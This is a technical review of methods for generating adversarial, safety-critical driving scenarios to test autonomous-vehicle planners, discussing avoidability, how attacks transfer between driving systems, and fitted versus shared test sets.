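In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, researchers at Huawei write the upper layer in signal temporal logic, which expresses requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a speed or a gap. One specification requires the vehicle ahead to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, so that an ego vehicle that didn't react would hit it.

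Each requirement has a score that is positive when the traffic meets it. For the braking requirement, before scaling, the score over the one-second period is

score = the lowest value of (braking − 3.5)

If the vehicle brakes at 4.0, 3.8 and 3.0 m/s² at three successive moments, the score is −0.5. The requirement fails, and the score directs the solver to increase braking at the third moment. Because the vehicle may start braking at various times, the program takes the highest score over all permitted start times. The same formula therefore guides the search and checks the result.

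The specification also assigns every requirement to one road user, and only that road user may move to satisfy it. Without this rule, the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe would be to move the attacker back to where it came from. When the researchers removed the rule, valid scenarios fell from 71% of 400 attempts to 1%. The ego vehicle is also not allowed to respond until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible.

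Generation runs in this order:

1. A language model drafts the specification from a description.
2. A checker looks for errors, such as an ego vehicle that reacts to an attack before it could have seen it, and returns them to the model for repair.
3. The solver takes an existing traffic scene and changes the attacker's path as little as possible. During this step, the ego vehicle keeps to its original path.
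4. With the attack fixed, the solver calculates a response that keeps the ego vehicle safe.
5. The program accepts the scenario only if every requirement holds.

This method fits the lower layer to a reference path rather than to the reactions of the driving system under test. On nuScenes, the reference path comes from a traffic model. On CommonRoad, a collection of driving scenes, it comes from Diffusion Planner, one of the planners tested later.

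The researchers then froze the scenarios for the comparison with unedited scenes described earlier. They list attacks that adapt to the planner under test as future work.

The CommonRoad results give a rough indication of transfer. The attacks were built around Diffusion Planner's plan, and that planner failed 10 percentage points more often than in the unedited scenes. Flow Planner failed 15 points more often under the same attacks. The intervals overlap widely, though, and the transfer gain is unknown because there were no attacks built around Flow Planner's plan.

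The severity setting from the earlier comparisons is a number in the upper layer. In the lead-vehicle braking scenarios, it can require that by the time the ego vehicle is allowed to react, it must brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop behind the other car. This requirement is not specific to either planner tested on CommonRoad, where Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%.

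It's less clear that logic is a better upper layer than ordinary code. Across six language models, specifications led to valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts, while code written by the same models did so in 100. But in the comparison the researchers chose in advance, the advantage was 4 points, with an interval from −8 to 14. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types the data could represent, but only one for four of them.

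### What stays the same when the car changes

The four methods can all reuse a description, but they fit the lower layer to different things.

| Method | What the lower layer is fitted to | Driving systems in the main tests | Scenario for a new system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatScene | An SAC agent | SAC, PPO, TD3 | Same script; the attacker can wait for the car |
| ScenGE | One path of the ego vehicle | SAC, PPO, TD3 | Same background paths and main attack script |
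| *KG-ASG* | A recorded or predicted path, then each controller's own path | IDM, Cruise, Expert | Refitted up to five times |
| Role-typed specifications | A reference path | Diffusion Planner, Flow Planner, a reactive planner | Frozen |

The choice of driving systems limits what the first two tests can show. The ChatScene table shows that SAC, PPO and TD3 agents can have very different crash rates. But like the agents in *SafeBench*, they had no module for predicting what pedestrians will do and no camera input, so the tests could not reveal errors in predicting pedestrians' movements or detecting pedestrians in images.

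Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner are more capable, but both are learned planners that receive other vehicles' positions directly. The reactive planner adds some variety, and its extra failures in the frozen scenarios are some evidence that the effect isn't confined to learned planners.

*KG-ASG* has the opposite problem. Its controllers probably drive quite differently, but the higher rates in its table come from scenarios fitted to each one. To measure transfer, the researchers would have to run the scenarios refitted to IDM, for example, on Cruise and Expert without changing them.

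### Isolating the effect of the description

Comparing a semantic generator with an older one changes too many things at once. A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of one generator, with the same starting scenes, candidate paths, number of runs, rules and limit on how far a vehicle may move. One version would receive a description of the danger, and the other could choose any vehicle and any manoeuvre.

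The tester would run both versions against each of several driving systems, then try every resulting scenario unchanged on the others. Xu and colleagues used a similar layout, but this experiment would also need each system's failure rate in the unmodified scenes. The effect of the description on transfer is then

transfer gain with the description − transfer gain without it

If the gains were 0.45 and 0.20, the description would account for 0.25. If they were equal, any advantage of semantic methods in earlier tests probably came from their triggers, their budgets or how their developers chose the scenes.

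Refitting needs a different control, because a new search may find a crash from almost any description. The tester would collect the descriptions that defeated the source and refit them to the target. They would then do the same with an equal number of descriptions drawn at random from the same language model. The value of the borrowed descriptions is

r_T(descriptions that defeated S, refitted) − r_T(random descriptions, refitted)

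where r_T is the target's failure rate, as before. If the target fails in 60% of the first set and 55% of the second, knowing what defeated the source was worth only five points, and the search did the rest.

*KG-ASG* already has most of what the first experiment requires, including a version without the language model. Generating a scene with up to five retries takes 10.91 seconds, so 500 scenes for each of three controllers, with and without the plan, would take about nine hours on the same hardware. The researchers would also have to apply the rule against support-vehicle collisions to both versions, or they would again be testing the rule along with the description.

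## Hard for every car or impossible for any car

The surest way to make every driving system fail is to stage a crash that no car could avoid. Suppose another car cuts in 5 m ahead and the gap closes at 10 m/s. Even a car that reacts instantly and brakes at 9 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, would need a gap of 5.6 m to match the other car's speed in time, so it will crash unless it can steer away. Steering hardly helps, because without braking the cars collide in half a second, and even at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² a car moves only 1 m in that time.

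A scenario in which no car can avoid a crash transfers perfectly, because every target crashes in it, whichever car the search used. If no car crashes in the unmodified scene, the transfer gain is 1 for every pair. A search that maximises the lowest danger score over several cars can also produce such a scenario.

Unavoidable crashes can also make unrelated cars appear to share weaknesses. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 60 of 100 scenarios, and two cars each fail half of the other 40, independently of each other. Each car fails 80 scenarios. The second car fails 70 of the 80 that the first car failed, or 88%, which looks like strong transfer. Among the avoidable scenarios, it fails 10 of the 20 that the first car failed, or 50%, which is what chance would produce.

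A high transfer rate therefore proves little unless the scenarios are avoidable. Cars can still be compared in an impossible scenario by their impact speed. In the 5 m cut-in, a car with no reaction delay would hit the other car at about 11 km/h, while car Y from the earlier example would hit it at 36 km/h because it would still be reacting. But most of the transfer tests described so far only count crashes.

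### Avoidable by whom, and from when

A scenario is avoidable if a driver could prevent the collision by driving in a lawful and physically possible way. To apply this definition, a tester has to decide how skilled this imagined driver is and when the driver can start to act.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* settles both points formally. A scenario counts as avoidable if there is a path for the ego vehicle that

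- stays within set limits on acceleration and turning
- follows the original plan until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible
- stays on the road
- touches no other road user, unless one runs into the ego vehicle from behind.

The second condition matters because almost any crash is avoidable with enough foresight. But this definition doesn't count precautions a driver might have taken before the attack began, such as slowing down, as car Z did in the earlier cut-in example.

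The same scenario can be judged hard or impossible depending on how well the imagined driver drives. The table uses the earlier cut-in, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, and adds an invented reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². This driver therefore needs 14.6 m.

| Gap at the cut-in | No delay, 9 m/s² (needs 5.6 m) | Car X (needs 11.25 m) | Reference driver (needs 14.6 m) | Car Y (needs 18.3 m) |
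| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 8 m | No crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 13 m | No crash | No crash | Crash | Crash |
| 16 m | No crash | No crash | No crash | Crash |

If "avoidable" means avoidable by perfect braking, only the 5 m scenario is excluded. The 8 m scenario still counts as a fair test, and both X and Y fail it. If "avoidable" means avoidable by the reference driver, only the 16 m scenario remains, and X passes it.

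In this example, X brakes better than the reference driver, so no scenario that the reference driver could avoid defeats both cars. If a tester uses a human standard to decide which scenarios are avoidable, those scenarios will transfer poorly to cars that exceed that standard. Real driving systems can't be ranked on a single scale like this, though. A car with excellent brakes may fail to notice a cyclist whom any careful driver would see, so a scenario that a careful human could avoid can still defeat several good systems.

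### Leaving a way out

Testers can enforce avoidability by calculating everywhere the ego vehicle could still go. Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, call this space the drivable area. It covers the road that the vehicle could occupy at each moment without a collision, and it leaves out any state that leads inevitably to a crash. Their program doesn't maximise danger. It looks for traffic that brings the drivable area close to a small target size:

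mismatch = the sum over time of w(t) × (A(t) − A_target(t))²

A(t) is the size of the drivable area at time t, and w(t) sets how much each moment counts. The search goes like this:

1. The program shifts the starting position or speed of one vehicle slightly and measures how the drivable area changes. It repeats this for every vehicle.
2. It assumes that these effects add up, and calculates the combination of shifts that should bring the area closest to the target.
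3. If the new scenario leaves no drivable area at all, the program halves the shifts, one at a time, until a way through reappears.

In the cut-in example, hard braking leaves 14.4 m to spare if the gap is 20 m and 0.4 m if it is 6 m. At 5 m, hard braking no longer prevents a collision, so the program would return to a larger gap.

*Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Klischat and Althoff, extended the method to junctions. Their program can change each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, and the target is a chosen fraction of the area the ego vehicle could drive in on an empty road. In one example from the CommonRoad collection, the program turned a harmless junction into one where a car from the left ignores the ego vehicle's right of way. The ego vehicle can avoid a crash by braking hard or swerving right, even though, as Klischat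 and Althoff note, the other driver would be to blame for one. They add that a planner should still protect its passengers in such cases.

The search doesn't use any driving system, so its results can't be fitted to one. Klischat and Althoff argue that this makes comparisons between planners more objective and would allow a database of generic critical scenarios. The argument is good for fairness but only plausible for transfer, because a small drivable area doesn't guarantee that planners will fail. If braking in lane is the only way to avoid a collision, many planners will do it.

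The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. Klischat and Althoff limit the ego vehicle's acceleration to 5 m/s², which is cautious for a car that can brake harder. But they look only three seconds ahead, and at 60 km/h a car braking at that rate needs 3.3 seconds to stop. The calculation also uses the future paths of the other vehicles, which are not available to a real car. Althoff and Lutz allow a stricter version that excludes every place another vehicle might go, so that the remaining space is safe whatever the others do.

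### A limit inside the search

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang et al., 2026) applies a similar limit while the attack unfolds. A neural network trained on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset predicts how likely each possible next move of the attacking vehicle is. The program considers only the 20 likeliest moves, so that the attacker drives roughly like a human. Of the moves that still let the ego vehicle escape, it picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle. The limit isn't absolute, because if none of the 20 leaves an escape, the program picks the one it estimates to be least bad.

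The test for an escape uses the value

V(s) = the minimum over ways of driving of (the maximum over time of h)

Here h is −1 while the two vehicles keep a minimum distance and 16 once they come closer. V is −1 if at least one way of driving from state s keeps that distance throughout, and 16 if none does. Calculating V exactly would take too long, so a second network estimates it from 300,000 interactions recorded in simulation.

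Cui and colleagues first tested each attack against a car that replayed its recorded path, and then let Diffusion Planner drive. The table gives the percentage of Waymo scenarios with a collision in the first test and the percentage that Diffusion Planner solved in the second.

| Generator | Collision with the replayed car | Solved by Diffusion Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaFeR | 76.1 | 86.5 |
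| SaFeR without the escape limit | 82.7 | 52.7 |
| ADV-BMT, a competing method | 91.5 | 32.4 |

Removing the limit barely changed the first figure, but the share of scenarios that Diffusion Planner failed to solve rose from 13.5% to 47.3%. Some or all of the extra failures may be crashes that no car could have avoided, so the rise alone doesn't show that the attacks transferred 3.5 times as well without the limit.

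Cui and colleagues go further and conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but this doesn't follow. A planner proves a scenario avoidable by solving it, but it may fail simply because it drove badly. For the same reason, the 13.5% of SaFeR's scenarios that Diffusion Planner failed could be excellent tests or impossible ones. The researchers also used Diffusion Planner to collect some of the interactions that trained the escape network, so the network's estimates of what is escapable may partly reflect what this planner can do.

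Because the experiment has only one reacting planner, it can't measure transfer between driving systems. It mainly shows that most of the attacks are avoidable, and therefore not very effective against this planner.

### ScenePilot's boundary

Ruan and colleagues' method, ScenePilot, targets the narrow band between these outcomes, where a crash is physically avoidable but the driving system fails to avoid it. At every time step, it uses a learned estimate of how close the ego vehicle is to a crash and a second score for how much room the vehicle physically has to avoid one. If the second score is below a set margin, or about to fall below it, training pushes the attacker to give the ego vehicle more room. Otherwise, it pushes the attacker to increase the risk.

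The room score starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye, but drops the reaction time. It compares the room the car has with the room it needs, both along the road and across it, and gives some credit for swerving. With the remaining shortfalls written as fractions of the room needed, it is

room score = 1 − √(shortfall along the road² + shortfall across it²)

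A positive score doesn't guarantee that a good car could avoid a crash, although Ruan and colleagues treat it that way. A car with only 40% of the room it needs in each direction, after the credit for swerving, still scores 1 − √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.15, and it might not survive. The score also rejects some situations that a good car could survive, because it assumes the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s². In the cut-in example, a car that brakes so gently would need 16.7 m instead of 5.6 m.

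The band seems narrow. During training, the attacker caused a collision in 37.6% of runs when the required margin was between 0 and 0.1, but only 7.0% when it was between 0.3 and 0.35. At 0.35 there were no collisions.

ScenePilot's mean collision rate of 89.3%, which includes the source agent SAC, is 6.2 points above ChatScene's. The table separates the agents.

| Generator | SAC | PPO | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
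| ChatScene | 82.5 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| ScenePilot | 94.6 | 88.5 | 85.0 |

ScenePilot's lead is largest on SAC and disappears on TD3. Over PPO and TD3 alone, it is 3.4 points.

Most of these crashes were probably avoidable. The best evidence is another experiment in the paper, in which Ruan and colleagues trained the SAC agent further on ScenePilot's scenes and tested it on routes it hadn't practised, with scenes from several generators. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, so the same agent, with the same four inputs, could get through nearly all of the scenes. It may not have learned to handle the danger, though, because too much of this training can teach an agent to stop and wait. For this reason, the researchers considered only versions that completed at least 30% of the route.

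### Seven systems and one left turn

The earlier left-turn test used 100 cases generated against CARLA's Autopilot. It covers a wider range of driving systems and includes the older generator KING for comparison. AIM-BEV is a learned planner that receives exact information about the scene, TransFuser drives from raw sensor data, and BehaviorAgent follows written rules. The table gives the percentage of cases with a collision.

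| Driving system | KING | ScenePilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot (source) | 9 | 11 |
| AIM-BEV | 0 | 15 |
| TransFuser | 4 | 16 |
| BehaviorAgent | 77 | 77 |
| TD3 | 20 | 57 |
| SAC | 60 | 79 |
| PPO | 96 | 88 |
| Mean | 38 | 49 |

The mean combines two groups with very different crash rates. Autopilot, AIM-BEV and TransFuser crashed in 11% to 16% of ScenePilot's cases, and the other four systems in 57% to 88%. But ScenePilot caused clearly more crashes than KING for AIM-BEV and TransFuser, a more interesting result than those for the reinforcement-learning agents. The transfer gain is still unknown because the baseline is missing.

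The table also gives some evidence about whether the crashes were avoidable. If each case ran once per system, Autopilot completed 89 of the 100 without a collision, so at most 11 were impossible. The PPO agent crashed in 88, so at least 77 of its crashes happened in cases where Autopilot avoided a collision. But Autopilot may have avoided some of these collisions by reaching the junction earlier or later. Its results therefore show that safe driving was possible from the start of the scenario, but not that a collision was still avoidable once the danger appeared.

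Testing only SAC, PPO and TD3 would not have shown any of this. Those agents take four numbers as input and crash often, so a rate near 90% across them is weak evidence about a system that detects the other car and brakes for it.

### A careful driver in the same situation

Xiao and colleagues judge each crash after it happens. They keep the attacking vehicle's path fixed, replace the driving system with a model of a careful driver, and rerun the encounter. If the careful driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the driving system. The model follows the same route as the tested car but controls its own speed. It brakes gently when a hard stop by the other vehicle would leave too little room, and harder as a collision becomes imminent, with a realistic delay before the brakes take effect.

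They repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with RSS. The table gives the percentage of collisions that each model would have avoided. The first three rows use the same attacker and differ only in the driving system.

| | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original planner | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Simplified planner | 87.8 | 80.0 | 96.7 |
| CTG planner | 86.0 | 80.0 | 92.4 |
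| SAFE-SIM attacks | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Bezier-CAT attacks | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| STRIVE attacks | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

The last three rows are for attacks by other generators and support the objection at the start of this section. Methods that aim only for collisions can produce mostly crashes that a careful driver couldn't have prevented either. (The SAFE-SIM figures would fit a sample of just 29 collisions, so that row is less certain than it looks.)

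For the researchers' own attacker, the choice of model changes the result by up to 17 percentage points, but the conclusion holds. All three models would have avoided the same 73.8% of the original planner's collisions, and no model would have avoided another 2.2%.

The 87.8% and 86.0% for the new planners are shares of collisions, not crash rates. All three planners are diffusion models, so the result can't be extended to rule-based planners or systems that drive from camera images.

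The careful driver can brake but not steer, so some of the crashes it fails to avoid may still be avoidable. This probably explains part of the lower share at German roundabouts (57.5%), where vehicles often approach from the side. The check also makes crashes look more avoidable than they were, because the attacker repeats a fixed path, whereas the real attacker follows the ego vehicle and adjusts to it. A careful driver that escapes the fixed path might not have escaped an attacker that kept adjusting.

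### Do avoidable scenarios still transfer?

The natural way to combine the two requirements is to count only avoidable failures towards r_T, meaning those a reference driver would have prevented, and then calculate the transfer gain as before. This can change the result a lot, as in this invented example with 100 scenes.

| Target's failures | All | Avoidable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified scenes | 10 | 8 |
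| Attack borrowed from another car | 50 | 18 |
| Attack made for the target | 60 | 48 |

The transfer gain is (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.80 when all failures are counted and (18 − 8) / (48 − 8) = 0.25 when only avoidable failures are counted. Xiao and colleagues would only need to add the number of runs, results for unmodified traffic, and an attacker trained against each new planner.

The closest existing evidence comes from *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, whose frozen scenarios raised three planners' failure rates by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers had checked every scenario for avoidability.

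The program uses the attacker's future movements to find its safe path, which is an unfair advantage. So the researchers also tested a driver without this information on the 284 valid scenarios in their main comparison of generators. This driver waits out the same delay and then brakes in lane. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never had to brake harder than 2.0 m/s². In the planner tests, the reactive planner failed eight scenarios. In seven of them, it hit the attacker although the same simple response would have prevented the collision.

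Avoidable scenarios can therefore make several planners fail more often, though the effect is modest. All three planners receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so the result may or may not hold for systems that have to detect those vehicles first.

The scenarios may also have been too easy. In the lead-vehicle braking cases on nuScenes, half of the valid scenarios required no more than 0.5 m/s² of braking, about as much as lifting off the accelerator. At the highest severity setting, the median required braking rose to 2.0 m/s². The number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100 attempts, because fewer situations are that demanding and still avoidable.

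The two learned planners again responded very differently. On the 64 harder scenarios, Flow Planner's failure rate was 42%, compared with 13% on the default versions of the same cases. Diffusion Planner's was 11%, compared with 8%. A crash that was impossible to avoid would have made both planners fail, but most of the failures were Flow Planner's. The scenarios are therefore poor evidence of universal difficulty, but useful for telling the two planners apart.

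## When a test should be fitted to the car

When every car faces the same cases, testers can compare the results and don't have to run a new search for each car. They can find faults that only one car has by fitting the cases to that car, but it is hard to do both with one set of tests.

Suppose four cars each fail 15 scenarios. All four fail the same five, and each also fails ten that the others pass, which makes 45 different scenarios. A tester who keeps only the scenarios that at least two cars fail is left with five. Every car fails all five, so the tester can't use them to tell the cars apart, and a manufacturer that fixes all five still has ten of its car's 15 failures left to fix. SafeBench's selection rule works this way, and it dropped about a quarter of its scenarios.

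How much a shared set misses therefore depends on how many of a car's failures are its own.

### The targeting premium

The experiment with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* comes closest to putting a price on fitting. Both planners drive from camera images, so trying an attack on the real planner means rendering video. One scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and one attack needs around sixty tries. The researchers got around this as follows:

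1. They copied each planner's planning head, the part that turns a perceived scene into a path, and froze its weights.
2. They trained a small network to feed this head from the exact positions of vehicles and lanes. The copied head and the small network together form the surrogate.
3. They followed the surrogate's gradient to adjust an attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration until it met the ego vehicle on its planned path.
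4. They calculated an escape path for each attack. If no path cleared the attacker by 4 m after a one-second delay, they threw the attack away, which happened 15% of the time.
5. They rendered 50 scenes per planner and trained that planner's head to follow the escapes.

The search took about 30 processor-hours per planner, compared with an estimated 4,300 if it had run the real planner. The surrogate skips perception, which is reasonable here because both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions.

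The researchers then trained each planner on its own scenes and, separately, on the other planner's. They tested the results in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. A run scores 5 points if the car avoids a collision and at most 4 if it doesn't, with lower scores for harder impacts. The final score is the average over the three situations.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive: score | SparseDrive: collisions | DiffusionDrive: score | DiffusionDrive: collisions |
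| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 4.009 | 28.0% | 3.624 | 37.5% |
| Made against SparseDrive | **4.639** | **12.2%** | 3.837 | 30.8% |
| Made against DiffusionDrive | 4.460 | 15.7% | **4.394** | **19.2%** |

The targeting premium is the score after training on a planner's own scenes minus the score after training on the other planner's scenes. It is 0.18 for SparseDrive and 0.56 for DiffusionDrive.

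Each score is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. For both planners, every run on the planner's own scenes beat every run on borrowed ones. If the origin of the scenes made no difference, a planner's six runs would split this way by chance 1 time in 20, so the advantage is probably real. But the seeds varied the training and apparently not the search for scenes, so a different set of 50 scenes might have given a larger or smaller advantage.

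Much of the benefit still transferred in at least one direction. DiffusionDrive's scenes reduced SparseDrive's collisions 78% as much as SparseDrive's own scenes did. In the other direction, the figure was only 37%.

The researchers attribute the advantage of fitted scenes to weaknesses specific to each planner. The advantage may also be so much larger for DiffusionDrive because it seems to learn little from scenes that weren't made for it, while SparseDrive seems to learn from almost any dangerous scene. The researchers also trained both planners on 50 scripted scenes, with stationary and oncoming vehicles placed on the route without regard to the planner. This training cut SparseDrive's collision rate by 10.1 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the reduction from its own scenes, but cut DiffusionDrive's by only 3.2 points. Scenes generated by Challenger's method helped SparseDrive almost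 as much as the scripted ones and didn't help DiffusionDrive at all. The two planners also had different training settings, with much lower learning rates for DiffusionDrive.

Another comparison is more discouraging for sharing scenes between planners. When the researchers gave the scripted scenes the same kind of calculated escape path, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8%, the same rate it reached with SparseDrive's scenes. For DiffusionDrive, then, scenes from a compute-heavy search against another planner reduced collisions no more than simple scripted scenes did.

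All of this concerns training. The researchers also ran each untrained planner on its own 50 rendered scenes, where SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26. They don't report what happens when the planners swap scenes. The videos already exist, so the swap would take little extra work. Comparing its results with a run on the unmodified scenes would give the transfer gain.

### An attacker that keeps adapting

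ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, keeps refitting its attacker while the car learns. The attacker proposes 32 paths for one vehicle. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with the car's five most recent drives through the same scene and estimates how much reward the car would lose. ADV-0 then trains the attacker to prefer the more harmful path in each pair of proposals, with a penalty for straying too far from recorded traffic. The car then trains against the updated attacker.

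The reward covers progress as well as safety, so the attacker also gains by making the car stall or leave its lane. In one test, choosing paths only for their chance of a collision produced crashes in 57% of runs and other failures in 8%. Choosing them by how much reward the car lost produced crashes in 51% of runs and other failures in 21%, which a tester counting only collisions would miss.

The researchers say that tuning the attacker to a specific driving policy teaches it that policy's weaknesses, but their results support only a weaker claim. The table gives the percentage of scenes that ended in a crash for a car controlled by the IDM rule and for one controlled by a PPO agent.

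| Attacking vehicle's path | IDM car | PPO agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded, no attack | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Untuned attacker, chosen by the traffic model's own scores | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Untuned attacker, most harmful of 32 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Tuned attacker, most harmful of 32 (average of six) | 45.8 | 40.7 |

The six tuned attackers had each practised against an agent trained with a different algorithm. Against the PPO agent in the table, their crash rates ranged from 39.1% to 42.0%, and the lowest belongs to the attacker that had practised against PPO. Tuning also helped slightly more against the IDM car, which none of the six had practised on. It therefore seems to have produced a better attacker in general, with no sign of an advantage against its own type of victim. (The PPO agent in the test had trained only on recorded traffic, so it may have driven quite differently from the one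 the attacker practised on.)

Choosing the most harmful path had a much larger effect than tuning, at 21 points for the IDM car and 24 for the PPO agent. To choose it, the researchers ran the car through the original scene and then looked for paths that would interfere with its route. Some of the effect comes from using a harmful path, even one not fitted to that car. Choosing paths using another car's route would help show how much comes from the fitting. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier evidence on timing.

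A fitted test can also become outdated. In another experiment with TD3 agents, the researchers tuned an attacker to the untrained agent and then kept the attacker fixed. The agent that trained against it crashed in 37.8% of test runs, compared with 34.4% for an agent trained only on recorded traffic and 25.5% for one trained against an attacker that kept adapting. A company that fits a test set to this year's software and reuses it next year may have a similar problem, though an outdated test set would only find fewer failures, not make the driving worse as outdated training scenarios apparently can.

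### Crashing less often but much faster

*Evaluation as Evolution* describes E², which runs a new search against each driving policy without using the policy's internals. It runs the policy once, uses times to collision to find the vehicles most likely to conflict, and steers only a few of them. The lane-following planner and the IDM car crashed equally often but in different ways. The third policy, BITS, is partly learned and differs in another way.

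| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average speed difference at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-following planner | 51.4% | 2.1 m/s (8 km/h) |
| IDM | 51.4% | 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) |
| BITS | 25.7% | 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) |

BITS crashes the least often of the three, but its crashes may be the most damaging, since impact energy grows with the square of the speed difference. A shared set drawn from the slow collisions that the other two have in common could easily leave out the kind of crash that matters most for BITS.

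The figure for BITS is based on nine collisions in only about 35 runs. Only a replay would show whether BITS would have avoided the other two policies' slow collisions.

The lane-following planner then trained on its own failures. At the lower of two attack strengths, its failure rate fell by 100% on the scenes used to tune the training. On held-out scenes, it fell by 30% to 37.5% across the two strengths. A test fitted closely to a car can therefore make a repair look better than it is if the repair is checked on the same cases.

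### Moving scenarios or moving the generator

Two theses from the University of California, Irvine, take opposite approaches to reusing test scenarios. *Transferring Test Scenarios Between Autonomous Driving Systems* addresses the problem that each driving system and simulator has its own formats for scenarios and maps, so a scenario that exposes a serious bug in one often won't run in another. The thesis presents a converter for the movements of other road users and the changes of traffic lights, and compares how driving systems behave in the original and converted scenarios.

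Conversion makes a replay possible, though the timing still suits the first car.

*Transferring A Testing Technique Among Autonomous Driving Systems* adapts a scenario generator, scenoRITA, to Autoware instead of reusing existing scenarios. Earlier work had mostly tested such methods on Apollo. In the thesis, the adapted search found 63 unique violations of safety and comfort limits, which is good evidence that the method works on a second system. But because the scenarios were newly generated for Autoware, the violations can't show how many faults it shares with Apollo.

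A company with its own simulator is probably better off moving the generator, because that doesn't depend on the two systems having the same weaknesses. A converter is more useful for checking whether a known failure affects another system.

### Choosing old tests for a new model

A tester can also reuse tests with less effort by keeping a large library of them and using one model's behaviour to decide which to run on another. Ali tried this with lane-keeping in *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca.

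The library consists of 32,580 simulated roads. The built-in driver of the BeamNG simulator, which knows the whole road in advance, left its lane on 12,654 of them (39%). Ali converted the roads for the Udacity simulator and ran DAVE-2, which steers from camera images. DAVE-2 failed on only 545 (2%). Part of the drop may be due to the change of simulator, since Udacity's simpler physics makes a car easier to control, and the two tests may have used different limits for leaving the lane. Even so, a tester who used the old results to pick hard roads for DAVE-2 would have picked mostly easy ones.

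A second experiment kept the simulator fixed and compared DAVE-2 with Chauffeur, a network that uses earlier images as well as the current one. The program grouped sections of road by their shape and by how a model had driven them, using measurements such as steering and distance from the lane's centre. It then picked representative roads from the groups, totalling just under 9% of the library. The table shows the percentage of each model's failures that this selection caught.

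| Failures of | Selected using its own driving | Selected using the other model's driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAVE-2 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| Chauffeur | 78.4 | 74.2 |

A random selection of the same size would catch about 9% of failures. The borrowed selections kept 88% and 94% of the improvement over that baseline. Selecting by road shape alone caught less than 22% of DAVE-2's failures, so data on driving clearly mattered, but which system the data came from apparently mattered much less.

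The exact percentages are uncertain. Adding up the thesis's results for the 36 groups of roads gives 73% and 70% for DAVE-2, and 70% and 65% for Chauffeur. Five of the 36 rows also exactly duplicate other rows, although the thesis elsewhere gives those groups different sizes. Either way, the borrowed selections did almost as well as the fitted ones.

The failures overlapped less, and most of each model's failures were not shared. On average, Chauffeur failed on 42% of the roads where DAVE-2 failed, and DAVE-2 failed on 38% of the roads where Chauffeur failed. Each model failed on only about 1% of all roads, so a road where one failed was still far more likely than average to make the other fail.

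Some of the mismatch may be noise. DAVE-2 had 545 failures in the first experiment and 303 in the second, on what seem to be the same roads. Running each model twice on the same roads would show how often its results change.

These results suggest that shared tests work better when chosen for variety than for how many cars have already failed them. A set of only the roads that both models failed would contain 42% of DAVE-2's failures and 38% of Chauffeur's. A set chosen to represent many kinds of road and driving caught 65% to 74%, even when it was based on the other model. The results cover only lane-keeping with two similar networks, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

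### Fixed cases or ranges searched anew

A regulator writing a common catalogue has to decide whether to prescribe concrete scenarios, which stay the same for every car, or logical scenarios, whose parameter ranges a tester searches again for each car.

Fixed cases are easy to compare and repeat. A maker knows in advance what its car will face, and a regulator that fails the car can point to the exact case. But a maker can tune its car to the published values, and a fixed case can miss a serious fault, as one did in the lane-change experiment by Hauer and colleagues.

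Searching a range for each car addresses these problems, but it makes the result depend on the search as well as the car. A tester who runs 400 simulations will usually find milder failures than one who runs 4,000, so a car can look safer because its tester ran fewer simulations. A maker that runs its own search also has an incentive to search less thoroughly. Two cars that fail in different cases are also harder to rank, unless testers measure the severity of their worst failures in the same way.

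A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If a car passes 300 randomly drawn versions of the cut-in, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of all 160,000 concrete versions. That could still mean nearly 1,600 failures. A directed search is more likely to find them, but if it finds none, the tester can't put a similar limit on the failure rate, because the search didn't sample the range evenly.

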